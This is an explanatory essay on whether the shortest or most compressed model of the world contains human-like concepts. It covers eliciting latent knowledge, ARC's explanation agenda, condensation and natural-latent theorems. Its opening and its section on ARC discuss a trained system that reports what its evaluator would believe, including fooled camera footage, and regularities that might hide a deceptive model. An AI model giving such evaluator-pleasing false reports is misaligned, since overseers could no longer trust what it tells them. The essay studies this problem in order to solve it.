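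Even if an AI and its developers shared all their variables, the AI might not answer honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and consider training methods that give feedback only on behaviour and have no preference among equally capable systems. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, such a method may produce a system that says what the evaluator would believe, even if all the feedback during training was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in all situations will say what the evaluator would believe. A false answer about the diamond would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacked the concept.

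### ARC's bet on explanations

ARC now concentrates on finding explanations that predict a network's behaviour from an analysis of its computation, without having to run it many times. David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, set out doubts about this plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. Some regularities seem to have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" tending to follow "Barack". Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate these from regularities that might hide a deceptive model, such as a model having always behaved well when asked to.

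Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that would help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out might need another n bits of advice. Christiano thus accepts part of the 2021 argument, because the explanation grows with the network. But the same explanation would help answer many questions, so a question about the diamond could need little extra advice.

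In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which Christiano thinks is less than 50% likely. The second bet is closely related to the 2021 worry that understanding takes more work than prediction, except that gradient descent would now also search for the explanations. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

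Such an explanation would not have to use human concepts. A commenter asked what it would look like for a chess program. Christiano answered that it should predict the program's win rate more efficiently than playing the games would, and should predict a lower rate for games where the program isn't trying. The explanation would never contain the word "trying", and nobody could use it to teach a person the rules of chess. Another commenter objected that a network's weights determine what it computes but not which of the many possible summaries of that computation matter to people. The objection is serious for a question like "Did the AI do what I wanted?", but less so for "Is the diamond in the room?", where people already agree on what they are asking.

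The owner could use the same approach to ask how likely an investigation would be to find the diamond missing, without anyone having located a variable for the diamond. The answer would be misleading if the thief could fool the investigators too. Christiano acknowledges this problem and says that solving it will take philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of observations, not just the observations.

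## The case that shortness alone does not divide a program into concepts

The optimists about compression and the Alignment Research Center disagree about which variables the best model would contain. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* questions whether the shortest program needs distinct, meaningful variables at all. The mathematics only compares lengths, but Demski thinks many people who work with algorithmic information theory picture the shortest program for some data as a beautiful scientific theory of it. People can consult a scientific theory one part at a time, but they usually have to unpack a compressed file before using any of it.

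### Compression and condensation

Suppose someone records whether each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the days are independent. If half the days are sunny and a quarter each are cloudy and rainy, the best code writes 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, so each day has its own bits. If the three types are equally common, that code takes about 608 bits for an average year. Numbering every possible year of weather and writing down the number of the one that happened takes only 579. No bit of that number belongs to a particular day, and finding the weather on 10 March requires long division. The shortest record therefore keeps the days separate only if the probabilities of the three types are powers of one half.

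Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's alternative to compression, measures how much of a description someone has to read to answer a question. Demski compares it to running an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A guest may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The less text the clerk fetches in total, the better. A notebook on differential equations would be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If its contents were instead copied into the notebooks on those two subjects, a guest who asked about both would get the same material twice. If the two subjects were merged into one notebook, a guest who asked about only one would also get the text on the other.

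*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. One coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and three more tosses each pick one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The outcome contains 4 bits of information. The table compares two of the essay's ways of storing the outcome with one that keeps it all in a single block.

| Filing | Bits stored | Bits read for one word | Bits read for two words | Bits read for all three |
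|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately, with the topic repeated | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one block | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The topic once, then one bit for each word | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ruthenis's argument about shared information rules out the first filing, which stores the topic three times, but not the block. The block is exactly as short as the filing with an explicit "topic", so a learner that selected only for total length could choose either. The two differ only when somebody asks about fewer than three words.

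The same thing happens with data that look more like real measurements. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A neural network that turns one long random input into all 36 points does as well as possible on a question about the whole set, but badly on most questions about a few of the points. A model with separate variables for the centres of the groups and clusters comes much closer to the best possible result on these smaller questions. A small gap remains because a few points don't determine a cluster's centre exactly.

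### Storing concepts as prototypes

Perhaps the way to get concepts out of a compressor is to require it to write its description in terms of them. A learner could describe a Game of Life grid by storing each repeated pattern once, as a prototype, and putting a pointer wherever the pattern occurs. Suppose the grid contains only still lifes, which are patterns that don't change from one step to the next, such as the beehive, a ring of six live cells. Prototypes can point to smaller prototypes, so "beehive with tail" can reuse "beehive", and the top prototype is the entire grid. The shortest description of this kind would plausibly use categories that a person who plays with the Game of Life would recognise.

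Even in the Game of Life, the scheme is limited because it only finds exact repeats. A tail can join a beehive in four ways, and each needs its own prototype. The problem is much worse outside the Game of Life. Two oak trees are alike in many ways, but no tree-sized arrangement of atoms occurs in both. A search for exact repeats might find strands of DNA and other common molecules, but it would miss the trees.

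The obvious repair is to allow approximate matches and charge for the difference. Conditional complexity seems made for this. If P is a prototype oak and I is a particular oak, then K(I|P) is small when the tree is easy to produce from the prototype. The cost of a concept with n instances becomes

K(P) + K(I₁|P) + … + K(Iₙ|P) + c₁ + … + cₙ

where each c covers details such as the instance's position. The learner looks for the set of concepts with the lowest total cost that still reproduces the world, and stores anything that belongs to no concept uncompressed. It has to pay for the differences, since otherwise any prototype could stand for anything.

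This version fails completely. The reason is an inequality that holds for any prototype and instances, up to small terms:

K(P, I₁, …, Iₙ) ≤ K(P) + K(I₁|P) + … + K(Iₙ|P)

To see why, take the shortest program that prints P and, for each instance, the shortest program that turns P into that instance. A short wrapper can run the first program, pass its output to each of the others, and print all the results. Together, these form a single program that prints the collection, and its length is the right-hand side plus a few bits for the wrapper and for marking where each piece ends. The shortest program for the collection can't be longer than this one and may be shorter.

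Suppose the learner uses one prototype, the entire world W, with one instance, which is also W. The total description length is K(W) + K(W|W) + c, which is barely more than K(W) because K(W|W) is only the length of an instruction to copy the input. Adding a short wrapper to any set of concepts that reproduces the world gives a program that prints W, and no such program is shorter than K(W). No other set can therefore have a noticeably shorter total, so the learner ends up with a single concept that covers everything.

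Concepts need to share only a little information for merging them to shorten the program. In a wood with 100 oaks and 100 beeches, for example, the prototypes for both species might include the same 1,000 bits about the local wind and soil. Merging the prototypes saves those 1,000 bits and adds at most 200, one per tree to mark its species. The birds in the wood also have something in common with the trees, so merging them too makes the program shorter still. If two concepts share nothing, merging them barely changes the total length, as with the block of words. So under this scheme, dividing the program into concepts either makes it longer or leaves its length almost unchanged.

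### A limit on the size of each concept

Oaks and beeches had to merge because neither prototype could refer to a common description of the wind. Another way to fix this would be for the learner to use a hierarchy of generating functions, each of which produces instances of one concept and may call any function below it. A function for oak leaves would produce an average leaf when given no input, and odder leaves when given longer inputs. Generating functions also make the concepts more focused. The old scheme allowed any short program to convert a prototype into an instance, so a prototype apple could have been close to a textbook about apples. A generating function that produced both apples and textbooks about them would have to be more complicated, since it would also need to describe paper and ink.

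To prevent one function from describing everything, this version sets a limit θ on the complexity of each function, counting only what it adds to the functions below it. The learner minimises the total

K(Γ₀) + K(Γ₁|Γ₀) + … + K(Γₙ|Γ₀, …, Γₙ₋₁) + ℓ

where Γ₀ to Γₙ are the functions and ℓ is the length of the input that makes the top one produce the world. The limit imitates the chunking that Ruthenis describes, in which people build up complicated things from parts they can hold in mind.

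The limit applies to functions but not to their inputs, so the learner could get around it by making one function an interpreter for a general-purpose programming language and passing it the shortest program for the whole world as an input. The total length would be K(W) plus the length of the interpreter. The result would formally be a hierarchy, but all the content would be in one long string.

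Limiting the inputs as well would block this, but some parts of the world may be large and not break down into simple pieces, and those need long inputs. Lowering θ until no single function could be an interpreter might not work either, because several simple functions could form one together, just as the simple rules of the Game of Life are enough to build a general-purpose computer. Restricting the functions to kinds of computation poorly suited to building interpreters might work, but that would add a requirement beyond shortness, and nobody knows which restriction would be enough. It's also unclear how to choose θ. These failures don't prove that every such scheme must fail, but so far the hierarchy has not produced the concept of an oak tree, even in a world that never changes.

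### Using a structure in unintended ways

The interpreter is an example of a more general problem. When a search can use a flexible enough structure, the best solution it finds may use that structure for a purpose its designer did not intend.

Suppose people write a quantum chemistry simulator and require the learner to use it. The learner chooses only the starting state of the simulated world and the bridging rules, which convert the state at each step into a predicted observation. People know what the simulator's variables stand for, so they hope to inspect the state and find, say, the carbon atoms of a diamond.

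But a simulator that can represent matter in this detail can also represent a computer. The learner could choose a starting state in which simulated atoms form a computer, run a different prediction program on it, and use the bridging rules to extract the answers. That program could be more accurate than the simulator, which uses approximations and leaves out gravity. It could also need much less computation, since it wouldn't have to track every atom on the planet. Anyone looking for the diamond among the simulated atoms would then find only parts of the computer.

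The detour takes extra bits because the starting state has to specify the computer. The number of extra bits is fixed, while a better prediction program saves bits on every further observation. With enough data, the savings exceed the extra bits unless the intended use of the simulator predicts just as well.

Designers of neural networks met a mild form of this problem in the 1990s. Long short-term memory networks contain cells meant to store information over time, but early in training the networks tended to use them as constant offsets. Convolutional networks are a more encouraging case. Their architecture can only treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, so training can't undo this. Such a guarantee requires a less flexible structure, which is hard to impose on a model that has to describe the whole world.

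### Whether reuse brings the parts back

Optimists can reasonably reply that Ruthenis's point about storing shared information once also applies to shared computation, so an efficient program should contain something like functions that it calls repeatedly. Systems that build libraries of functions by compressing programs rely on the same idea. Even if a learner's output looks like one enormous function, someone who examined it closely enough should find modules inside.

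One objection is that cellular automata make poor test cases. The temperature and pressure of a gas predict much of its behavior, even though countless arrangements of molecules share the same values. Such averages are of little use in the Game of Life, where one stray cell can change everything nearby. High-level variables may therefore be more useful for predicting the physical world than for predicting Conway's grid.

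Reusing code saves bits. Suppose a program needs the same 200-bit piece of code in three places. Writing it out each time takes 600 bits. Defining it once as a function takes 210 bits and each call takes 20, for a total of 270. The saving is the same whatever the code does, even if the three places use its result for unrelated purposes. For example, a program that needs the number 7 for both the days of the week and the notes of a scale can store it once.

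Programmers who play *code golf*, a game in which the shortest program for a task wins, often exploit overlaps like this, and their winning entries are hard to read. Henry Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that automates something similar. It tries every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until one gives the right outputs on a set of test inputs. Cox (2008), in an article also called *Superoptimizer*, explains that a sequence that passes the tests is usually correct, though not guaranteed to be, and that a person can check it.

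One of Massalin's examples is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. An ordinary compiler turned it into nine instructions. Massalin thought most programmers would need eight and clever ones could manage six. The search found a version with four. It uses two registers, which hold numbers, and the carry flag, a single bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction overflows. The table shows each step for the inputs −5, 0 and 7.

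| Instruction | Carry flag afterwards | Second register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Double the input | 1, 0, 0 | Whatever it held before |
| Subtract the second register and the carry from the second register | 1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Negate the doubled input, subtracting the carry as well | 1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Double the second register and add the carry | Not needed | −1, 0, 1 |

After the first instruction the carry flag means "negative", and after the third it means "nonzero", so a reader who labelled it "negative" after the first step would misread the third. No instruction tests whether the number is positive, although an ordinary version would begin with that test. Anyone can tell from the final answer whether the number is positive, but this isn't explicit anywhere in the program.

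Massalin also found evidence for the optimists' reply. The same pair of instructions extracts the sign of a number in both the sign function and the absolute value function, and another short sequence recurs in the programs that find the larger and the smaller of two numbers. A reader could name these pieces and look for them in other programs.

Another program converts two-digit decimal numbers to binary. The computer stores each digit in four bits, so it holds 47 as 16 × 4 + 7, or 71. The obvious method is to separate the digits and multiply the first by ten. The shortest program found subtracts six times the first digit from the stored number, which gives 71 − 24 = 47. Massalin built a longer program, for eight-digit numbers, from three separate searches, so a person had already made some of its divisions. That weakens the evidence from its first six instructions, which seem to reuse a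 meaningful part by converting four pairs of digits at once in the same way.

A single search could reach only programs of about a dozen instructions, which leaves little room for reuse. In a much longer program, large shared pieces would probably reflect something real, because two unrelated tasks are very unlikely to need the same 200 bits by chance. Small chance overlaps are far more common, and a shortest program would exploit those too. The most likely result seems to be a program with recognisable large parts but messy boundaries, where a piece that mostly handles oak trees also does a little unrelated work. How much this would matter to the diamond's owner depends on whether the extra work changes the answer to her question.

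### Other reasons to keep parts separate

One reason to prefer a modular program is that it's easier to change. As *What program structures enable efficient induction?* points out, a single new observation can rule out the current shortest program, and the next shortest may look nothing like it. A learner that had to start again each time would waste a lot of work. If its model had loosely connected parts, only a few of them could be responsible for any error, and the learner could repair those and keep the rest. People seem to update their beliefs more like this. For example, someone who learns quantum field theory still uses the concept of a strawberry.

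That suggests looking for "strawberry" in what many likely programs have in common. A concept that survives every change of theory has to correspond to information that all the successive programs contain, even if each stores it differently. This approach doesn't restrict how the programs are written, and it suits Solomonoff's learner, which already predicts with a mixture of programs. It only narrows the search for human concepts, because the programs will also share plenty of information that people have no word for.

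Making a model of the world easier to interpret may also make it less efficient. *AI in a vat* (2025) derives a basic trade-off between the two, and identifies a unique smallest model among those that an agent could compute in real time. Uniqueness would be useful for comparing two agents, but it doesn't make the model easier to read.

Condensation also needs more than the goal of answering questions with as little to look up as possible. It relies on a system of tags, which Demski finds rather artificial. If clerks could choose notebooks by any rule, they would have the least to look up with a separately compressed answer to every possible request and no shared notebooks. Counting storage as well would penalize that arrangement, because it takes up so much space. If only storage counted, everything would go into one compressed block. *Condensation* suggests that a useful theory of abstraction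 might lie somewhere between these extremes, though it would still ignore the time that the clerks spend working out their answers.

Eisenstat has proved that, under certain conditions, two good condensations of the same data must have closely related variables. The original theory measured a condensation's quality with scores based on the length of the text retrieved. Eisenstat's more recent work replaces these scores with direct conditions on the variables, for example that someone could work out a widely shared variable from a small part of the data. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat writes that these conditions have no clear relation to compression, and lists connecting the two as an open problem.

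## When two good models must share variables

Two learners can make the same predictions and still describe the world in different variables. Eisenstat's result about pairs of condensations is one of a few theorems that give conditions under which a variable in one good model must be present, in some form, in every other good model. If ordinary human concepts met such conditions, the owner of the diamond could expect to find those concepts even in a model that nobody had designed to be readable.

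### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of this work grew out of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which makes three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can capture everything about it that matters far away. Someone across the road from a tree can see its height and the colour of its leaves, but hardly anything over there depends on the position of a single molecule in the tree. The second claim is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and the third is that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

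In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan separate this hypothesis from a mathematical one, which describes natural abstractions as information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. The theorems concern the mathematical version. They can show that good models must share certain variables, but whether "tree" is one of them also depends on facts about trees and people.

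In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer some everyday evidence for convergence. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings almost completely before they heard it. This is good evidence that people share concepts before they share words, but weaker evidence about other kinds of minds, because babies also have similar brains and needs.

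### Natural latents

Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a model explains them with a latent variable, a variable in the model that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that the latent variable might meet.

The first is *mediation*, which means that the two parts are independent once you know the latent, so learning one doesn't help you predict the other. For example, early rolls of a loaded die help you predict later ones only because they reveal the die's bias, so they don't help once you know the bias.

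The second is *redundancy*, which means each part determines the latent on its own. In a close-up photograph of a red bicycle frame, any small patch reveals the colour.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. In the earlier example of a photograph with two animals of the same species, let the first animal be X₁ = (s, a) and the second be X₂ = (s, b), where s is the species, a and b are the individual details, and all three are independent. The species is an exact natural latent because you can determine it from either animal alone and, once you know it, the first animal's details give you no information about the second's. The first animal's details are not a natural latent, because you can't determine them from the second animal.

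The main theorem is that a latent M that mediates between the parts X₁ and X₂ determines any latent R that is redundant across them. Because R is redundant, R = f(X₁) and R = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. For any given value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has one possible value. Each value of M therefore determines the value of R.

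So any latent that fully explains why the two animals resemble each other must contain enough information to work out their species, even if it has no separate entry for it. Suppose a model numbers the 32 species from 0 to 31 and stores two numbers. The first is a random number from 0 to 31 that encodes some of the first animal's markings, and the second is that number plus the species number, wrapping round after 31. Neither number alone reveals the species, but subtracting the first from the second, again with wrapping, does. The theorem guarantees only that the species can be recovered from the latent, not that the latent represents it explicitly.

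The result survives small errors. Write H(Y|Z) for the average number of bits needed to record Y for someone who already knows Z. If the two parts still share ε₁ bits of information after you know M, and each part leaves at most ε₂ bits of R unknown, then

H(R|M) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority side.

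### When a translation is guaranteed

The translation theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each built a model. They agree on how to divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same probabilities to them. Each uses a latent that mediates between the parts, but Alice doesn't know which latent Bob has chosen. She can be sure that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent.

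One direction follows from the theorem above, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. The other direction assumes that Alice's latent is a function of whatever mediator Bob chooses. Bob could choose X₁, which mediates trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could also choose X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

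A little noise is enough to break the guarantee. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and let X₂ match it with probability 0.9. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent, it mediates exactly, but knowing only X₂ leaves about 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. If Bob uses X₂, translating his latent into Alice's gives the wrong value a tenth of the time. A third agent might posit a hidden coin toss that X₁ and X₂ each independently match with probability 0.947. All three agents make identical predictions, but none of their latents is an exact function of another's.

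Alice couldn't have avoided this by choosing better. An exact natural latent requires some feature of X₁ to equal some feature of X₂ every time. Here all four combinations of the two bits can occur, so the only feature they always share is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the bits tend to match. X₁ and X₂ share 0.531 bits of information, but no variable contains exactly that information.

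More data can fix this. Suppose each part contains five noisy copies of the hidden toss instead of one. The majority in either part is then wrong about one time in 740, which leaves less than 0.015 bits of uncertainty about the hidden toss, and the third agent's latent becomes almost perfectly natural. For a loaded die, Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500 instead of treating 1,000 rolls as separate parts.

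Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Every chunk of gas that contains many molecules gives almost the same, very precise estimate of the temperature. Because molecular motion is chaotic, the detailed states of distant chunks should be nearly independent once you know the temperature. Any latent that explains what the chunks have in common must then come close to determining the temperature. This depends on someone choosing chunks of a suitable size, since a single molecule's speed reveals very little about the temperature.

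The parts can also be the same system at two different times. If you shuffle a pack of cards thoroughly, the order afterwards is independent of the order before, but the colour of the backs stays the same. The colour is therefore a natural latent between the two times. Solid objects might similarly qualify, because they last for hours while the air around them mixes.

Wentworth and Lorell think that capable systems will often represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so it suits a system that can pass only limited information from one stage to the next. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it suits a system that must cope with losing some inputs. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuition, and neither limited information flow nor the need to tolerate lost inputs is quite the same as selection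 for the shortest program.

### Concepts in several layers

A natural latent holds what every part has in common, but many concepts apply to only some of the parts. All the leaves in a forest share a climate, the leaves on one oak share a genome, and the leaves on one branch share its exposure to the sun. Condensation allows a separate latent for each group of observations.

Eisenstat calls the variables that people want to ask about the *givens*. For any group A of givens, a condensation may include a latent Y_A that contributes to all of them, and anyone who has all the latents that contribute to a given must be able to compute that given. The *conditioned score* for a question about a set Q of givens is

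score(Q) = the sum of H(Y_A | every Y_B where B contains A and is larger), over all groups A that overlap Q

The reader collects every latent that bears on any part of the question, and each one adds to the score only the bits that the broader latents don't already supply. The score is always at least H(X_Q), the information in the answer. A condensation is *perfect* if its score equals H(X_Q) for every question.

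The 36 points in four clusters from the information-desk discussion are an example. In the best-organised model, one latent gives the shape of all the clusters, which is round or stretched along one of two diagonals. Other latents give the centres of the two groups and the four clusters. A sequence model instead generates each point from all the points before it. The table uses invented sizes: 2 bits for the shape, 8 for each group's centre, 6 for each cluster's centre and 5 for each point.

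| Model | Score for the first point | Score for the last point | Score for all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 17 | 17 | 220 |
| Each point generated from all earlier ones | 17 | 220 | 220 |
| One random input for all points | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Shape, groups, clusters and points | 21 | 21 | 222 |

The gap between a score and its lowest possible value has two sources. One is uncertainty about the latents that remains after you see the answer, such as the 4 bits that a single point leaves unknown in the last model. The other is dependence between latents that the broader latents don't explain.

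Eisenstat's uniqueness theorem compares two condensations of the same givens. For any group A, each condensation has a bundle consisting of Y_A and the latents for all larger groups that contain A. If both condensations are perfect, the bundle from one determines the corresponding bundle from the other. The theorem compares bundles because the two models may divide the information between levels differently. If the scores are only close to perfect, some information can end up in neighbouring latents, and the theorem limits how many bits of one bundle remain unknown given a slightly larger bundle from the other.

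Natural latents are a special case. A natural latent Λ becomes a condensation with Λ at the top, each given stored separately below it, and the other latents empty. The score for Q is H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xᵢ|Λ) for the givens in Q. Mediation makes this sum equal to H(Λ, X_Q). Redundancy means that X_Q already determines Λ, so the score is H(X_Q), the lowest possible. Conversely, for any set of givens in a good condensation, the latents that contribute to at least two of them together mediate between those givens. You can nearly recover these latents from all but one of the givens, although a single given may not be enough.

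Perfect condensations don't always exist. One example is the bit that copies another with probability 0.9. If the top latent is X₁ and a second latent records whether X₂ differs from it, answering a question about X₂ alone takes 1.469 bits, although the answer contains only 1. The two fair coins and the variable for whether they match are even worse. Each of these three givens contains 1 bit, each pair contains 2, and all three together also contain 2, so making every score perfect would require a top latent of 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bits. Ruthenis's procedure for sorting shared information also had difficulty with these coins, and Eisenstat's uniqueness result doesn't help when no good condensation exists.

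### Looser conditions and harder cases

In 2026, Eisenstat proposed a weaker standard called *almost perfect condensation*. It limits the number of latents and requires the latents for different groups to be nearly independent, given the latents the groups share. It also requires each latent to be recoverable from any large enough sample of the givens it contributes to, but no longer from a single given.

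In Eisenstat's example, each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice from a set of loaded dice, and every die contributes to many observations. One sum reveals little about either die's bias, but many sums can reveal all the biases. If two almost perfect condensations of the same data have latents that contribute to sufficiently different groups of givens, Eisenstat expects the latents to match one to one. If the groups are too similar, a small set of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other.

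These conditions originally had no clear connection to compression, but now they have a partial one. A low conditioned score implies both the near-independence and that the latents can be recovered from the givens. The reverse implication needs the stronger condition that even the givens in a small question are enough to recover the relevant latents.

Eisenstat also describes realistic data that the theory handles badly. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's position and rough shape, and others might describe its branches. If the branches are tiny, you can still estimate the overall shape from a sample of points that misses one of them. If a branch makes up a third of the tree, you can't estimate the shape without it, and information about the branch becomes hard to separate from information about the shape. The theory works best when concepts differ greatly in scale,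 but many parts of ordinary objects are too similar in scale for this.

Two good models of a random walk might not share variables. Suppose someone takes 1,000 steps, each left or right at random. One model cuts the walk at the halfway point and records the position there, then does the same to each half, and so on. Another makes its first cut after 400 steps and continues dividing from there. Both models get the independence relations exactly right, because once you know the walker's position at some moment, earlier positions don't help you predict later ones. Yet the first model's variable for step 500 may have no counterpart in the second, and you can then only estimate it from a few of the second model's variables. Neither set of cuts is the correct one. If many human concepts are like these cuts, a good model could lack them and still be fairly simple to translate into human terms.

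### From probability models to programs

All of these results concern random variables, whereas the shortest program for a set of observations is one particular string of bits. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extends natural latents to programs. In its example, a customer and a bartender both learn by Solomonoff's method. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink, asks for "one of those", and gets what they expected. The problem is to explain how the two agreed on a kind of drink from one example.

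The essay treats each drink in the bar as a string. A latent string mediates if it and a separate remainder for each drink together form nearly the shortest description of the whole collection. A latent string is redundant if, for each drink, it and some remainder form nearly the shortest description of that drink alone. If one latent string Λ mediates and another, Λ′, is redundant, then K(Λ′|Λ) is small, meaning that a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ.

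Suppose also that the drinks fall into groups, each with its own natural latent, and that drinks in different groups share no information. Then the grouping is unique, because any two drinks that share information must belong to the same group. Real drinks all share some information, such as being liquids in containers, so the essay treats these facts as background knowledge for both learners. It also assumes that the learners have already divided the bar into the same individual drinks, which it describes as a very large simplification.

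This version guarantees a short translator, whereas the probability version guarantees only that some function exists. The guarantee has an error proportional to the logarithm of K(x), where x is the whole collection. For a collection with a complexity of a billion bits, the logarithm is about 30, and an unspecified constant multiplies it. The 5 bits that name one of 32 species would fall within that error, since a short program could print the answer without examining anything. The theorem gives a meaningful guarantee for large latents, such as a full description of what oaks have in common.

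The essay gives no worked example of strings with a natural latent, but the two animals suggest one. Let s, a and b be long strings of coin tosses, and let one observation be s followed by a, and the other s followed by b. Then s should be a natural latent, because storing it once alongside a and b gives nearly the shortest description of both observations, and storing it with just a or b gives nearly the shortest description of the corresponding observation.

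Even here, the shortest program doesn't need a separate part for s. A single block that encodes all the observations counts as a mediator, as long as the remainders pick out the right observation. You can recover s by running the block to print the first observation, then reading s from that observation. The theorem therefore supports the claim that concepts are recoverable, but it doesn't address Demski's doubt about whether the shortest program has meaningful parts.

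Condensation has more trouble with strings. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. It would be natural to use one latent for the 70% and another for each bit. With 10,000 bits, an efficient code needs about 8,813 bits, but 10,000 separate latents need at least 10,000, because a string's length must be a whole number of bits. The condensation must either ignore the 70% or merge bits into blocks, and with blocks, answering a question about a single bit requires reading more code. Eisenstat may have a way round this, in which the top latent generates a probability distribution that determines the code lengths of the others.

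A short translator can also be too slow to use. One of the standard results behind the algorithmic theorem relies on a method that recovers the shortest program for a string by running every program of that length until one outputs the string and halts. These instructions are short, but for a 1,000-bit program there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to run. Other translations could be slow even if carefully designed. If Alice's latent is a pair of primes with thousands of digits each and Bob's is their product, each latent determines the other, but only the translation from Alice to Bob is easy. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle", and add that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

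### Agreeing on the predictions and the parts

The theorems assume that the agents' predictions agree, which is least plausible in the cases that worry the Alignment Research Center. Its predictor is valuable because it can predict things that people can't, so it and the owner will often assign different probabilities to the same footage. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two parts in question, so the agents may disagree about everything else. That condition could hold on ordinary days in the vault, but the owner most needs a translation on unusual days, when her own predictions would fail.

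The choice of parts causes a related problem. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two cameras. If nobody can tamper with them, each picture reveals whether the diamond is there, and any model that explains why the pictures agree must contain that information. But if a thief can send the same false picture to both cameras, neither picture reveals this. Both still reveal whether there *appears* to be a diamond, which is what Christiano and colleagues' human simulator would report. The weight on the pedestal and a jeweller's later examination might be better parts, as long as no thief could fool both.

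Two agents who agree on every prediction can also get different natural latents by dividing the observations differently. Suppose four photographs show each of two dogs in each of two gardens. If Alice sorts the photographs by garden, both piles show the same dogs, so her natural latent is what the dogs look like. If Bob sorts them by dog, his natural latent is what the gardens look like.

Both agents could acquire both concepts by trying both divisions. But even 100 observations can be split into two parts in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, so the agents would need some reason to try the same ones. Demski similarly says of condensation that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. People with similar eyes who live among similar objects may easily agree on a frame. Asking whether a program selected for shortness would favour the same frame is close to asking the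 original question.

### Whether the shared variables would be human concepts

Almost two years after Wentworth announced the programme, Jenner and colleagues critiqued its progress, methods and relevance to AI safety. They were not convinced that its theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether minds converge. They also found that several of its key claims lacked theoretical support, and Wentworth largely agreed.

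One of those claims was that natural abstractions are small. It drew on the Telephone theorem, which Chan proved formally for the critique. As information passes through a long chain of variables, each piece is eventually either lost or passed on perfectly, so whatever reaches the far end must be information that all the later variables share exactly. Wentworth had tended to assume that this shared information would be only a small summary, but conceded in reply that this is arguably false in general.

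DNA is a good counterexample to the idea that natural abstractions are always human-like concepts. As long as the world contains many similar trees, knowing the DNA sequence they share helps you predict a great many distant things. If only one tree were left, most of its sequence would predict nothing elsewhere. The shared sequence is a plausible natural abstraction, but nobody could hold it in mind, and people used the concept "tree" for thousands of years without knowing that the sequence existed. A good model of forests might have to contain this sequence, and the model's owner could at best learn it.

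The plants that gardeners call weeds may have little in common except that gardeners don't want them, so a model of plants alone would have no use for the category. The category would become useful in a world with gardeners, because they keep pulling weeds out of flower beds. A concept that depends on what people want can become natural once enough people act on it. This is some reason to expect a model of human society to contain concepts that a model of chemistry or botany wouldn't.

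People also need shared concepts to talk to one another, whether or not those concepts improve prediction. They may therefore favour variables that others can identify from their own point of view. A lone learner searching for the shortest program has no need to communicate, so people's concepts may overlap more with one another's than with the program's.

*Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the hypothesis more directly, and the debate over it soon turned to what would count as evidence against convergence. Many existing systems use different abstractions, but supporters don't regard this as a refutation. They could reasonably reply that a simple system may not have learned enough about its environment to need the shared variables, but then the hypothesis makes few predictions until someone specifies how capable a system has to be. The theorems suggest a fairer test: choosing parts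 of the world that two capable systems predict equally well, checking that a natural latent exists over them, and looking for it in both systems.

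## How the programming language changes which program is shortest

Two learners can see the same data, predict it equally well and both choose the shortest program, yet end up with different programs because they measure length in different programming languages. The choice of language changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by at most a constant, so it makes little difference when compressing or predicting large amounts of data. It matters much more for which variables the program uses.

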